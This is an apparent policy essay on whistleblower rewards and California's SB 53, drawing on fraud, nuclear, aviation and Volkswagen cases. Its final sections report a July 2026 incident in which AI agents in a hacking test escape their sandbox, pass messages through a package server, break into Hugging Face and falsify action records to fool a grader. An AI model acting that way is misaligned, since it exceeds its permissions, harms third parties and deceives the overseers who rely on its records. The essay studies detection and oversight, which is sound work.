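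That seems right for the number of suits. The evidence on quality is weaker, because the rulings could change outcomes directly. The paper notes that the first ruling gave the department a new reason to join suits, which was to stop whistleblowers and companies from striking deals at the government's expense. The study also compares larger rewards with smaller ones, so it can't show how many people would come forward if a law went from paying nothing to paying something, which is the choice California faces.

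Anyone may bring these suits, and about 70 percent of the whistleblowers whose court papers the researchers could find were employees. Of those employees, 59 percent were rank and file, 27 percent middle managers and 4 percent senior executives. Suits by rank-and-file employees ended in a settlement 25 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for middle managers and 33 percent for executives. Rank-and-file employees thus succeeded only slightly less often than senior ones, which weakens the case for limiting protection to a narrow group on the ground that others would misjudge what they see.

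### What whistleblowers lose

In 14 of the 17 cases (82 percent) where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person was dismissed, forced out or given much reduced duties. Jim Alderson, who received the $70 million, lost his job at the hospital company Quorum and moved through five towns in ten years. Other employees hid their identity. The paper gives their share as 45 percent in its introduction and 37 percent later, and its list of cases supports the lower figure.

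The case of Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, shows how little an employee can earn from exposing a fraud that did not cost the government money. He tried to bet against the company's shares but stopped when he realised that this was insider trading. Neither a short seller nor a newspaper would pay him. A lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract. He could not find another job, and someone broke into his home.

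Whistleblowers appear to have suffered less in the larger study. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers from listed companies. These people were out of work for about a year on average, and 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the old one. In a separate comparison, whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6 percent (about $6,500) lower than that of similar colleagues at the same companies, for as long as ten years afterwards. The researchers found no meaningful increase in divorces or bankruptcies.

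Part of the difference is probably selection, since the 17 employees in the older study had exposed frauds big enough to make national newspapers. The newer figure for lost income is also likely too low, because the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut and stayed in the same house would show no loss.

Against the lost income, Dey and colleagues set an expected reward of about $140,000:

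18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

The expected reward is nearly three years' pay for a typical employee on about $50,000 a year. But that is an average, and more than four whistleblowers in five receive nothing. The rest wait four years on average. An engineer at a frontier developer who earned $500,000 a year and lost the same 8.6 percent of pay would be $430,000 worse off over ten years, three times the expected reward, not counting any shares in the company.

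Whistleblowers also risk more than money, and money is not their only motive. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 whistleblowers from the pharmaceutical industry. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that half of them had health problems caused by stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia. All had filed qui tam suits, but the motives they mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism. Few had set out to sue. Nearly all the insiders first tried to fix the problem within the company, and sued after seeing how it responded. People who have just lost a career have reasons to present their motives in a good light. But if their account is even roughly true, the reward did more to make it possible for them to continue after their employer turned on them than to start them looking for wrongdoing.

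### Does protection work without a reward?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offered employees of listed companies a confidential channel for complaints and protection against dismissal, but no reward. SB 53 now offers something similar. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Act helped. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 frauds that ended before the Act (18 percent) and 5 of the 38 that ended afterwards (13 percent). They suggest that protection against dismissal is little comfort if colleagues become hostile and promotions stop, and none if the company goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

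The study found no benefit from the Act's protection, but it could easily have missed one, so it is weak evidence against SB 53. At the old rate, employees would have exposed seven of the later frauds, only two more than they did. Their share can also fall because others expose more frauds, and auditors' share rose sharply in the same period. Among frauds that auditors did not expose, employees found 20 percent before the Act and 17 percent after it. Weighted by the size of the fraud, their share rose from 15 to 24 percent. The data also end in 2004, when many employees may never have heard of the new protection.

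Research on workplace safety suggests that people report more when they have less to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly without paying anyone for information. After an increase, employees sent more safety complaints to the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had been keeping people quiet.

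Legal protection can have a similar effect, depending on how heavily employers are penalized for ignoring it. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) examines a rule that judges in most US states adopted between the 1970s and the 1990s. Normally an American employer can dismiss someone for any reason. Under the new rule, a worker fired for claiming injury compensation or reporting a danger could sue, and a jury could add punitive damages to the lost wages. Injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13 percent. Protections that state legislatures passed had a smaller effect on average, and clearly reduced injuries only where employers faced heavy penalties for violating them. The federal workplace safety law offers the weakest protection, with no fine for retaliation.

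SB 53 falls between the two. Its court rules favor the employee, but a $10,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer. California was also the first state to adopt the judge-made rule, in 1959, so an AI employee who is fired for reporting a danger may be able to claim punitive damages as well. That possibility could matter more to a company's lawyers than the fine does. But no court can undo some of the harms to the employee, such as a reputation for disloyalty in an industry where most people know each other.

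### False accusations and damaged trust

Critics of rewards expect them to attract people with weak cases who hope for quick money. In the study by Dey and colleagues, fewer than 30 percent of suits ended in a settlement, so many were weak or hard to prove, but that share did not fall when rewards grew. Dyck and colleagues offer weaker evidence against the critics. They report that 37 percent of lawsuits against health-care companies were frivolous, compared with 58 percent of other lawsuits (though their own counts, 13 of 30, give 43 percent for health care). These lawsuits were brought by shareholders, not whistleblowers, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the chance of a reward tempts employees to make things up.

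In Dey and colleagues' data, larger rewards did not lead employees to stop warning their managers and go straight to the government. The rewards had no measurable effect on how many employees reported internally first, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect. Of the 1,666 employee whistleblowers, 897 said they had told someone at the company before suing, most often a direct supervisor or top management. They said that the company had ignored the problem in 60 percent of cases, tried to cover it up in 10 percent, and opened an investigation in 6 percent. These responses come only from people who sued, and leave out every case in which a company listened and fixed the problem.

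It is harder to find out whether rewards make colleagues distrust each other, because someone who becomes more careful about what they write in a shared document leaves no trace in court records. Dyck and colleagues, who made the health-care comparison, knew of no sign of such distrust in industries with qui tam suits, but thought the question needed study before anyone extended the system, according to a summary of their work. Distrust could do real harm at an AI company, because safety work depends on engineers admitting mistakes and describing failures openly.

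### The SEC's programme and fraud that never happens

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has paid for information about securities fraud. A whistleblower whose tip leads to a successful case receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC runs the case itself, so the whistleblower does not have to sue or appear in public.

Beri and Baker, who use 30 case studies to propose a similar office for AI, cite SEC figures from 2024 showing that about 62 percent of whistleblowers were insiders. The rest were outsiders. A famous example of an outsider is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Rewards evidently also attract people who have to infer from public information what an employee could see directly.

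The programme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Those 47 had mostly reported in earlier years, but the gap between the two figures still shows how many tips the office must sort through, and critics say that the 30 to 50 staff who do this are too few. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely lead to a penalty, because companies then still gain by obeying the law. That holds only if the office has the resources to check them. Otherwise, it may have to go through thousands of useless tips and reach a true warning about a model too late.

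Rewards may prevent fraud as well as uncover it. Berger and Lee, whose work is summarised in Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, used a score that estimates how likely a company's accounts are to be false, based on the accounts themselves. After the SEC's programme began, the score fell by up to 22 percent among companies that did not already face state laws rewarding whistleblowers. Chicago Booth also reported an earlier estimate by Lee that state reward laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. Companies might have learned to make their accounts look less suspicious without making them more honest. But in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd found the evidence on deterrence and on new information "rather encouraging" overall.

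### Is qui tam constitutional?

The US Constitution gives executive power to the president. Some companies facing qui tam suits argue that a private person who sues for the United States is using that power without having been appointed to any office. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, in Florida, accepted this argument in the *Zafirov* case, although most trial judges have rejected it, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). On 1 September 2026 an appeals court unanimously overturned her decision, holding that a person who brings a qui tam suit is not an "officer" whom the government must appoint. The ruling was narrow, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Mizelle's court must now consider whether qui tam suits take away the president's executive power and the president's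 duty to see that the laws are carried out.

Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have shown interest in whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are constitutional. Several cases could reach the Court, including a challenge to a $1.64 billion jury award that another appeals court heard in March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*. A further challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit, which ruled against Brook Jackson, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

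A reward for AI reports would not have to depend on whether private people may use the government's power to bring cases. Under the SEC's model, the government brings the case itself. The objection to private suits also concerns the federal president's power, so California could create its own reward without raising it.

### What could pay for a reward in AI?

Under both the False Claims Act and the SEC's programme, the reward comes out of what the wrongdoer pays. Beri and Baker would fund AI rewards the same way. They propose a share above the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the fines are very large, because AI staff who report give up unusually well-paid careers and companies can gain a lot by breaking the rules. They also say the reward must stay below the fine. If a $10 million fine produced a $12 million reward, a company and an employee could arrange a violation and share the $2 million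 profit.

SB 53's fines are too small to fund a large reward. At the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from even the maximum fine of $1 million. There may be no fine to share if a company's framework permits a dangerous release. Rewards based on penalties would therefore cover reports that a company broke its commitments but exclude some of the most serious warnings.

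California could instead pay fixed sums from a public fund or a levy on developers. Someone would then have to decide what a warning is worth, often without knowing whether an accident would have followed. It would be simpler to insure employees against losing their income if they report. The research on unemployment benefits suggests that replacing part of a lost income leads more people to report, and an employee would only have to prove that they reported in good faith and lost their job. To have much effect at a frontier developer, the payments would need to be far larger than ordinary unemployment benefits.

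Beri and Baker suggest that auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing could be excluded from rewards. The same reasoning might exclude safety staff, who are paid to look for danger. That would be almost the reverse of SB 53, which gives them special protection. But a salary only encourages them to find a problem and tell their manager, not to tell the attorney general after the manager has ignored it.

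A reward may already exist for reporting some AI practices. The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false or fraudulent claim for payment to the federal government, which could include a developer that sells it AI. Suppose an agency buys $20 million of access to a model under a contract stating that the developer has tested whether the model can help build a biological weapon, and the developer never ran the test. An engineer who knows this could file a qui tam suit. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe $60 million and the engineer would receive at least $9 million. The developer would argue that the model did the agency's work well, so the government lost little or nothing. Morrison Foerster describes the government itself pursuing contractors over their civil rights certifications, so a suit over a false statement about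 safety is plausible.

The engineer would have to know about both the missing test and the promise in the contract. Jackson's case suggests that a government that depended on the model could also ask a court to end the suit. The Act does not apply if the danger lies in a model that the company uses only internally, because nobody has billed the government for it.

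## Does the evidence on fraud carry over to safety risks?

Research on fraud suggests that people who come across wrongdoing in their ordinary work are best placed to detect it. But some of the worst things an AI company could hide are not much like fraud. Suppose a team trains a model, runs every test it promised and records a 2 percent chance that the model will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Managers read the results and release the model anyway. Nobody has lied, perhaps nobody has broken the law, and an auditor would find the files in order.

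### How an AI danger differs from a fraud

Recognising an AI danger may take more specialist knowledge than recognising fraud. Fraud normally leaves a false record, such as a hospital bill for a treatment that does not appear in the patient's notes, and a clerk who sees both documents can spot the mismatch without medical training. With an AI danger, the records may all be accurate but hard to interpret. If a log shows that a model looked up its own monitoring settings forty times during a test, an engineer needs to know how such models usually behave to judge whether this is a concern. Ordinary staff are better placed to notice when a record is missing, because someone who knows the testing schedule can see that a promised test was never run without understanding the science behind it.

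Most employees also know that fraud is illegal. SB 53 leaves many dangerous decisions lawful, so an employee who objects to one can't point to a broken rule and must argue that the danger is serious. Specialists can make that argument more credibly than their colleagues. The lack of a rule hinders regulators most, because an inspector with no rule to enforce has little reason to ask for a company's files.

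Fraud causes financial losses that can be measured. Short sellers and financial analysts, who exposed many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, earn their living from share prices. A dangerous practice that has not caused an accident has no victims who could sue, and it may never affect a share price. Outsiders who work for money therefore have less reason to look for it, which leaves mainly academics, journalists, campaigners and rival companies.

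Probability makes warnings harder to judge. A fraud has either happened or not, but someone who correctly warns of a 2 percent chance of disaster will look mistaken 98 times in 100. False alarms matter more too. Suppose that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, that a specialist raises the alarm about 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones, and that a non-specialist does so about 60 percent and 20 percent. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

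P(dangerous | specialist's alarm) = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

P(dangerous | non-specialist's alarm) = (0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 6%

An investigator would have to check about 4 warnings from specialists to find one real danger, and about 17 from other people. This is a good reason to check specialists' warnings first, but a weaker reason to protect only specialists, because other people still catch some of the dangers that specialists miss. If the two people in the example judge independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them flags a dangerous model, compared with 80 percent for the specialist alone.

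Specialists lose some of this advantage when they disagree. Accountants argue over how to value an asset, but they all agree that inventing customers is fraud. AI researchers disagree about more basic questions, such as whether a model that deceives its developer in a contrived test would do so in real use. A company can hire the experts who share its view, so an outside expert with real access to the model may add more than another in-house specialist.

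People also get used to a danger that has done no harm yet. An engineer who has watched AI agents run with loose permissions for six months has six months of evidence that nothing goes wrong, and so does the company's safety team. A new employee or a visiting evaluator is probably more likely to be alarmed.

### Which AI practices resemble fraud?

Of the six practices that can stay hidden, misleading public statements are the most like fraud, so the evidence on who exposes fraud should apply to them with little adjustment. The company's statement is a false record, and SB 53 forbids it if it is material. Anyone who sees both the statement and the internal results, as a press officer or product manager may well do, can tell that they conflict. If investors relied on the statement, it could be ordinary securities fraud.

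Misreported tests and concealed incidents resemble fraud, as long as someone at the company knows the truth. An incident that nobody recognised is different, because finding it takes someone who can read the logs. Weak security usually comes from neglect, so it is more like poor reactor maintenance than false accounting. Using a model internally in risky ways and releasing one despite a known danger resemble fraud least, since managers may do both openly and lawfully. For these practices, evidence from industries where people report physical hazards is a better guide.

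### Who reports problems at nuclear plants?

Anyone can complain to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the sites and companies it licenses. The NRC's *2008 Annual Trends Report* breaks down these complaints, which the agency calls "allegations", by source. Employees of the licensed companies made 35 percent, contractors' employees 22 percent and anonymous people 15 percent. Private citizens made 10 percent, the NRC's own staff 9 percent, companies acting officially 7 percent and interest groups 2 percent. The NRC counts former and current workers together, so the share from former workers is unknown.

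More recent reports chart the sources without giving percentages, but newer counts allow a partial update. From January 2022 to June 2026, the site totals in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* add up to 737 allegations about operating reactors from people outside the agency. According to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations From Onsite Sources by CY Received*, 681 of these, or 92 percent, came from current or former employees, contractors or anonymous people. The agency assumes that anonymous reporters work on site, so the true share from insiders may be a little lower.

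The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* breaks down onsite reports by source for two plants that had drawn unusually many. At Quad Cities in Illinois, plant employees made 73 percent of them and contractors' employees made 18 percent. At Saint Lucie in Florida, the shares were 75 and 21 percent, and 80 percent of the contractors' allegations coincided with outages, when a reactor shuts down for refuelling and repairs. At Vogtle in Georgia, where more than 11,000 people were building two new reactors in 2020, the NRC heard mainly from contractors' current and former staff. Each group's share of the reports seems to depend on how much of the work it is doing.

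Outsiders matter more when they can get hold of the product. Among non-reactor sites and sellers, fuel plants usually draw the most allegations, but for several years the agency received more about goods such as smoke detectors and luminous gunsights. It attributes this partly to consumers who noticed radioactive products for sale online. Members of the public can examine a gunsight but not a reactor's cooling system. Similarly, they can examine a released AI model but not one that a company uses only internally.

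The figures do not show directly whether safety specialists report more than their colleagues. The best evidence available is complaints from people who said their employer had punished them for raising a concern. In 2008, workers in maintenance, security, operations and health physics (radiation protection) made more than two-thirds of these complaints about reactors. Security and health physics staff work to control danger. Maintenance and operations staff repair and run the plant, and much of their work also affects safety. As with the fraud cases, we cannot compare reporting rates without knowing how many people work in each group.

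Many allegations also concern how managers treat people rather than physical hazards. In 2024, claims of punishment for raising concerns were the largest category of reactor allegations. Over the five years to 2024, the agency confirmed about 22 percent of reactor concerns and 47 percent of the others. The reactor figure is not far from the share of qui tam suits that end in a settlement, although the two measure different things. Hazard reports from a broad workforce may therefore be nearly as reliable as fraud reports.

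Nuclear companies themselves raised 48 percent of the 2024 concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, often to tell the NRC that they were investigating their own staff or managers. In 2023, companies and workers raised equal numbers of these concerns, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023*. Official channels can therefore bring wrongdoing to light. But nuclear companies depend on their licences and are monitored by resident inspectors, and frontier AI developers have neither constraint.

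### When people near the danger keep quiet

After complaints from the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, whose staff run the reactors. They concluded that senior managers had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. A separate team had interviewed 12 people in other departments and found that they felt free to speak. An average for the whole plant would have hidden the problem in operations.

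Northeast Utilities, the company whose misconduct George Galatis encountered, had a more serious version of this problem at its Millstone plant in Connecticut in the 1990s. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), separate investigations by the company, a contractor and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation. The commission fined the company $2.1 million, then a record, and the cost of repairs and idle reactors nearly bankrupted it.

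Contractors may be less likely to complain about such a climate. In 2022, plant employees raised six times as many concerns about discouraged or intimidated colleagues as contractors' employees did, according to the NRC's *2022 Annual Trends Report*. Contractors may have had fewer problems, or they may have decided to finish the job and leave rather than complain.

When someone does report a problem, someone else still has to check the claim properly. In March 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a warning about inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It asked the plant's owner to investigate. The owner found nothing, and the NRC could not confirm the claim either. In September a reporter supplied a video filmed by one of the guards, and the NRC then established that several guards had neglected their duty on several occasions. Others had seen this and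 deliberately said nothing.

The Peach Bottom guards worked for a contractor, and their whole job was to protect the plant. A sleeping guard does no visible harm until someone attacks, which may be why colleagues tolerated the sleeping. The case counts against the idea that people with responsibility for a risk will report it. It also shows how a regulator can miss a problem when it relies on the company to investigate itself. The Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'* quotes Barry Quigley, an engineer with 31 years at the Byron plant in Illinois, as saying that the regulator's investigations "don't find anything".

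### Pilots report what they see while flying

Aviation has a safety reporting system that relies mainly on the people who operate aircraft. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and has received more than two million confidential reports. Airline pilots file most of them, and private pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics file nearly all the rest.

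The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly hit the same mountain. The crew reported the hazard and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

NASA removes reporters' names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Pilots therefore have more reason to file than most people do. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is. The system deals mostly with honest mistakes, so it provides little evidence about dangers that managers want to hide.

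Pilots are hard to classify as either safety specialists or ordinary staff, because they know a great deal about flying and find hazards by doing it. Their closest equivalents at a frontier developer may be the engineers who train a model or work with its agents all day. On a narrow reading of SB 53, many of those engineers are not covered employees.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it accepted that some of its engineers had objected to the software in 2006. A supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. The cars went on sale, and none of the engineers told a regulator.

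The people who made the discovery were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits in ordinary driving. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars on the road with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. The group published the results in May 2014.

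The engineers had found the pollution but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, which did not solve the problem. California and federal regulators kept testing and threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions from superiors and told California officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. In September the company formally admitted the deception, which involved software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

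So insiders at Volkswagen knew about the cheating nine years before the public did. Outsiders with modest equipment started the investigation, and an insider then helped complete it. The case is strong evidence for independent testing, but only of products that outsiders can obtain. The West Virginia team could test the cars on any road it liked, whereas people outside a frontier AI company can't test an unreleased model however they like.

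### Thirty known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020, in 15 industries. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. For each case they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews, press reports and academic sources, and recorded 58 details. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their figures are ranges.

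At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they exposed. The two clear outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff, and Erin Brockovich, who investigated water pollution by a California utility. Roughly 80 percent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least a third of the whole sample were executives. Beri and Baker suggest this is because executives have the most access to information. Fame could also explain the share of executives, because newspapers are more likely to write about a vice president than a clerk. In the much larger set of qui tam suits that Dey and colleagues studied, most employee whistleblowers were rank and file.

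The published findings do not include counts of how people learned of the problem, or separate results for safety specialists. They do show that at least 90 percent understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, and that between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in it. Individual cases differ widely. Christoph Meili, a night guard at a Swiss bank, came across wartime records waiting to be shredded. John Barnett's job as a quality manager at Boeing was to find defects.

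At least 26 of the 30 appeared to have a moral motive. At least ten also had a grudge and eight a financial motive. At least 13 had feared retaliation, 14 had felt social pressure, and 12 had doubted that anyone would act. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. At least two-thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem.

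Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases, and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent of whistleblowers, while 17 to 30 percent ended up better off. These figures fit the larger studies of fraud reasonably well. Retaliation is probably not peculiar to fraud, since only 23 percent of the cases involved fraud and another 20 percent involved safety violations.

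Such a sample cannot show who is best at detection. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out employees who kept quiet and most of those whose warnings achieved nothing, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The share of insiders is also high partly because "whistleblower" usually means an insider. Few people would use the word for the West Virginia engineers, although they exposed one of the largest industrial deceptions of the century. The sample is also small, with 30 cases, of which only about six concern safety violations. Even in a random sample of 30 whistleblowers, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

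Single cases can still show where a warning fails. David Lochridge, who is in the sample, was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company that planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In January 2018 he warned his managers that the experimental carbon-fibre hull of their submersible might be unsafe. OceanGate dismissed him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint. The company later replaced the hull with another carbon-fibre one, which imploded in June 2023 and killed all five people aboard. Lochridge had the expertise, access and responsibility, and he had told both his employer and a government agency. In its 2025 report on the disaster, the US Coast Guard called the agency's slow handling of his complaint a missed opportunity to intervene.

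## Who noticed first when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented AI incident so far, and we can trace its detection almost day by day. Most of the record comes from OpenAI's technical report on what its staff and monitoring tools picked up between May and July. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

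The break-in began during a safety test in which OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents all installed software packages from the same internal server. No model has solved 198 of the exercises, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server to leave one another messages and then to reach the internet, where they tried to get material about the test from Hugging Face. An unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, was responsible for most of this activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

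### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Agents first left each other notes on the server in May, during training, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did next. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's incident response leaders still did not know that the message board existed. The team may have taken what it saw for a minor violation, or it may have told nobody who could act.

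During the delay, the research model kept training with the message board available. OpenAI thinks that rewarding such behaviour in training probably made the same idea more likely to come up in July.

On Saturday 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the package server, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason. One plausible explanation is that hacking was expected in a hacking test, so staff took an alert that would have been alarming elsewhere as a sign that the test was working.

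The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, and by 6 July they had rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker, JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

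The responders recognised a compromised server and repaired it. The fixes OpenAI lists all restrict what agents could do with the server, and none addresses why agents kept attacking it. A specialist in model behaviour might have asked why, but would have needed to know about the messages. Colleagues had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders running the response had not heard of it.

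### How Hugging Face caught the intruder

Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, using access tokens that users had exposed online and weaknesses in the way the site processes datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company shut the intruder out, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, a job that would usually take days.

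Hugging Face could have been quicker. Several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of a later report by Hugging Face. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and one of Hugging Face's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes "any day of the week". OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends, one of them the Independence Day weekend. The people on duty on weekends may not be the ones who know a test best.

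Hugging Face's staff were the first to recognise the activity as an attack on a real company and to stop it. They could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it was or whose. The company guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. A victim experiences the harm but may not see the practice that caused it.

### How OpenAI made the connection

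OpenAI first responded to the announcement as a customer, asking Hugging Face on 17 July whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's employees began to see signs of an escape only over the following weekend, according to a Reuters report cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

On Sunday 19 July, a new round of attacks on OpenAI's own systems set off the alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days before. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. Its evidence also included the name of OpenAI's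 package server. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour about seven weeks before anyone at Hugging Face did, but it took Hugging Face's evidence to establish what it had led to. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, connecting that behaviour to the break-in might have taken even longer.

Automated tools raised every alarm after May, at both companies, so the question of who is best placed to detect a danger becomes more about who decides what an alarm means. One of OpenAI's remedies is more automated monitoring. It used to monitor models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work, and it is extending this to training and tests. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it makes that claim now that it knows what to look for. An alert had also reached the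 on-call staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. The new rule for responding to alerts is probably more useful than the added monitoring. OpenAI now expects people paged about a severe alarm to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Would SB 53 have covered the people who saw the signals?

OpenAI describes the people involved only by function, so their legal status is partly a guess.

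| Group | Part in the detection | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed internal team | Saw messages and internet access around 26 May | Covered only if it was a safety team | Probably covered |
| On-call and incident responders | Handled the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Probably not covered | Covered if they work in security |
| Staff running ExploitGym | No signal credited to them by name | Covered | Covered |
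| Hugging Face's security staff | Found and stopped the intrusion | Not covered | Not covered |

On the narrow reading, SB 53's special protection would have covered the people who ran the test but not most of those who handled the alarms about it. The unnamed team of 26 May may have been the staff behind ExploitGym, in which case the narrow reading would have covered more of the people who handled the alarms. Neither reading covers Hugging Face's employees, because the law protects only people who work for frontier developers. They had little need of that protection, since their employer was the victim and wanted to publish.

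Wider protection against retaliation probably would not have changed the outcome. Neither company's account mentions anyone who wanted to warn the authorities but was afraid to. As far as the record shows, the failures occurred because people judged a signal to be minor or did not pass it on, and such protection does little to prevent either.

If a responder had disagreed with the advice of 27 June and wanted to go to the attorney general, they would have needed, even as a covered employee, reasonable cause to believe that agents scanning an internal network during a hacking test posed a substantial danger arising from what the law counts as a catastrophic risk. Few engineers would have claimed that in June. It was much easier to claim on 20 July, but by then OpenAI was about to announce the incident itself.

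### Was it a critical safety incident?

The state's Office of Emergency Services decided it was not. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing this on 10 August, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that did not happen here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take it apart condition by condition:

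- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.
- This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, so they considered this condition arguably met.
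- The episode must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. They thought this the hardest to satisfy, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

Evidence on the first condition came on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke, from a joint investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications they noticed were all small trials. These findings strengthen the case that the event was reportable but don't settle it, because the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor. Whether the third condition was met is as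 uncertain as it was in July.

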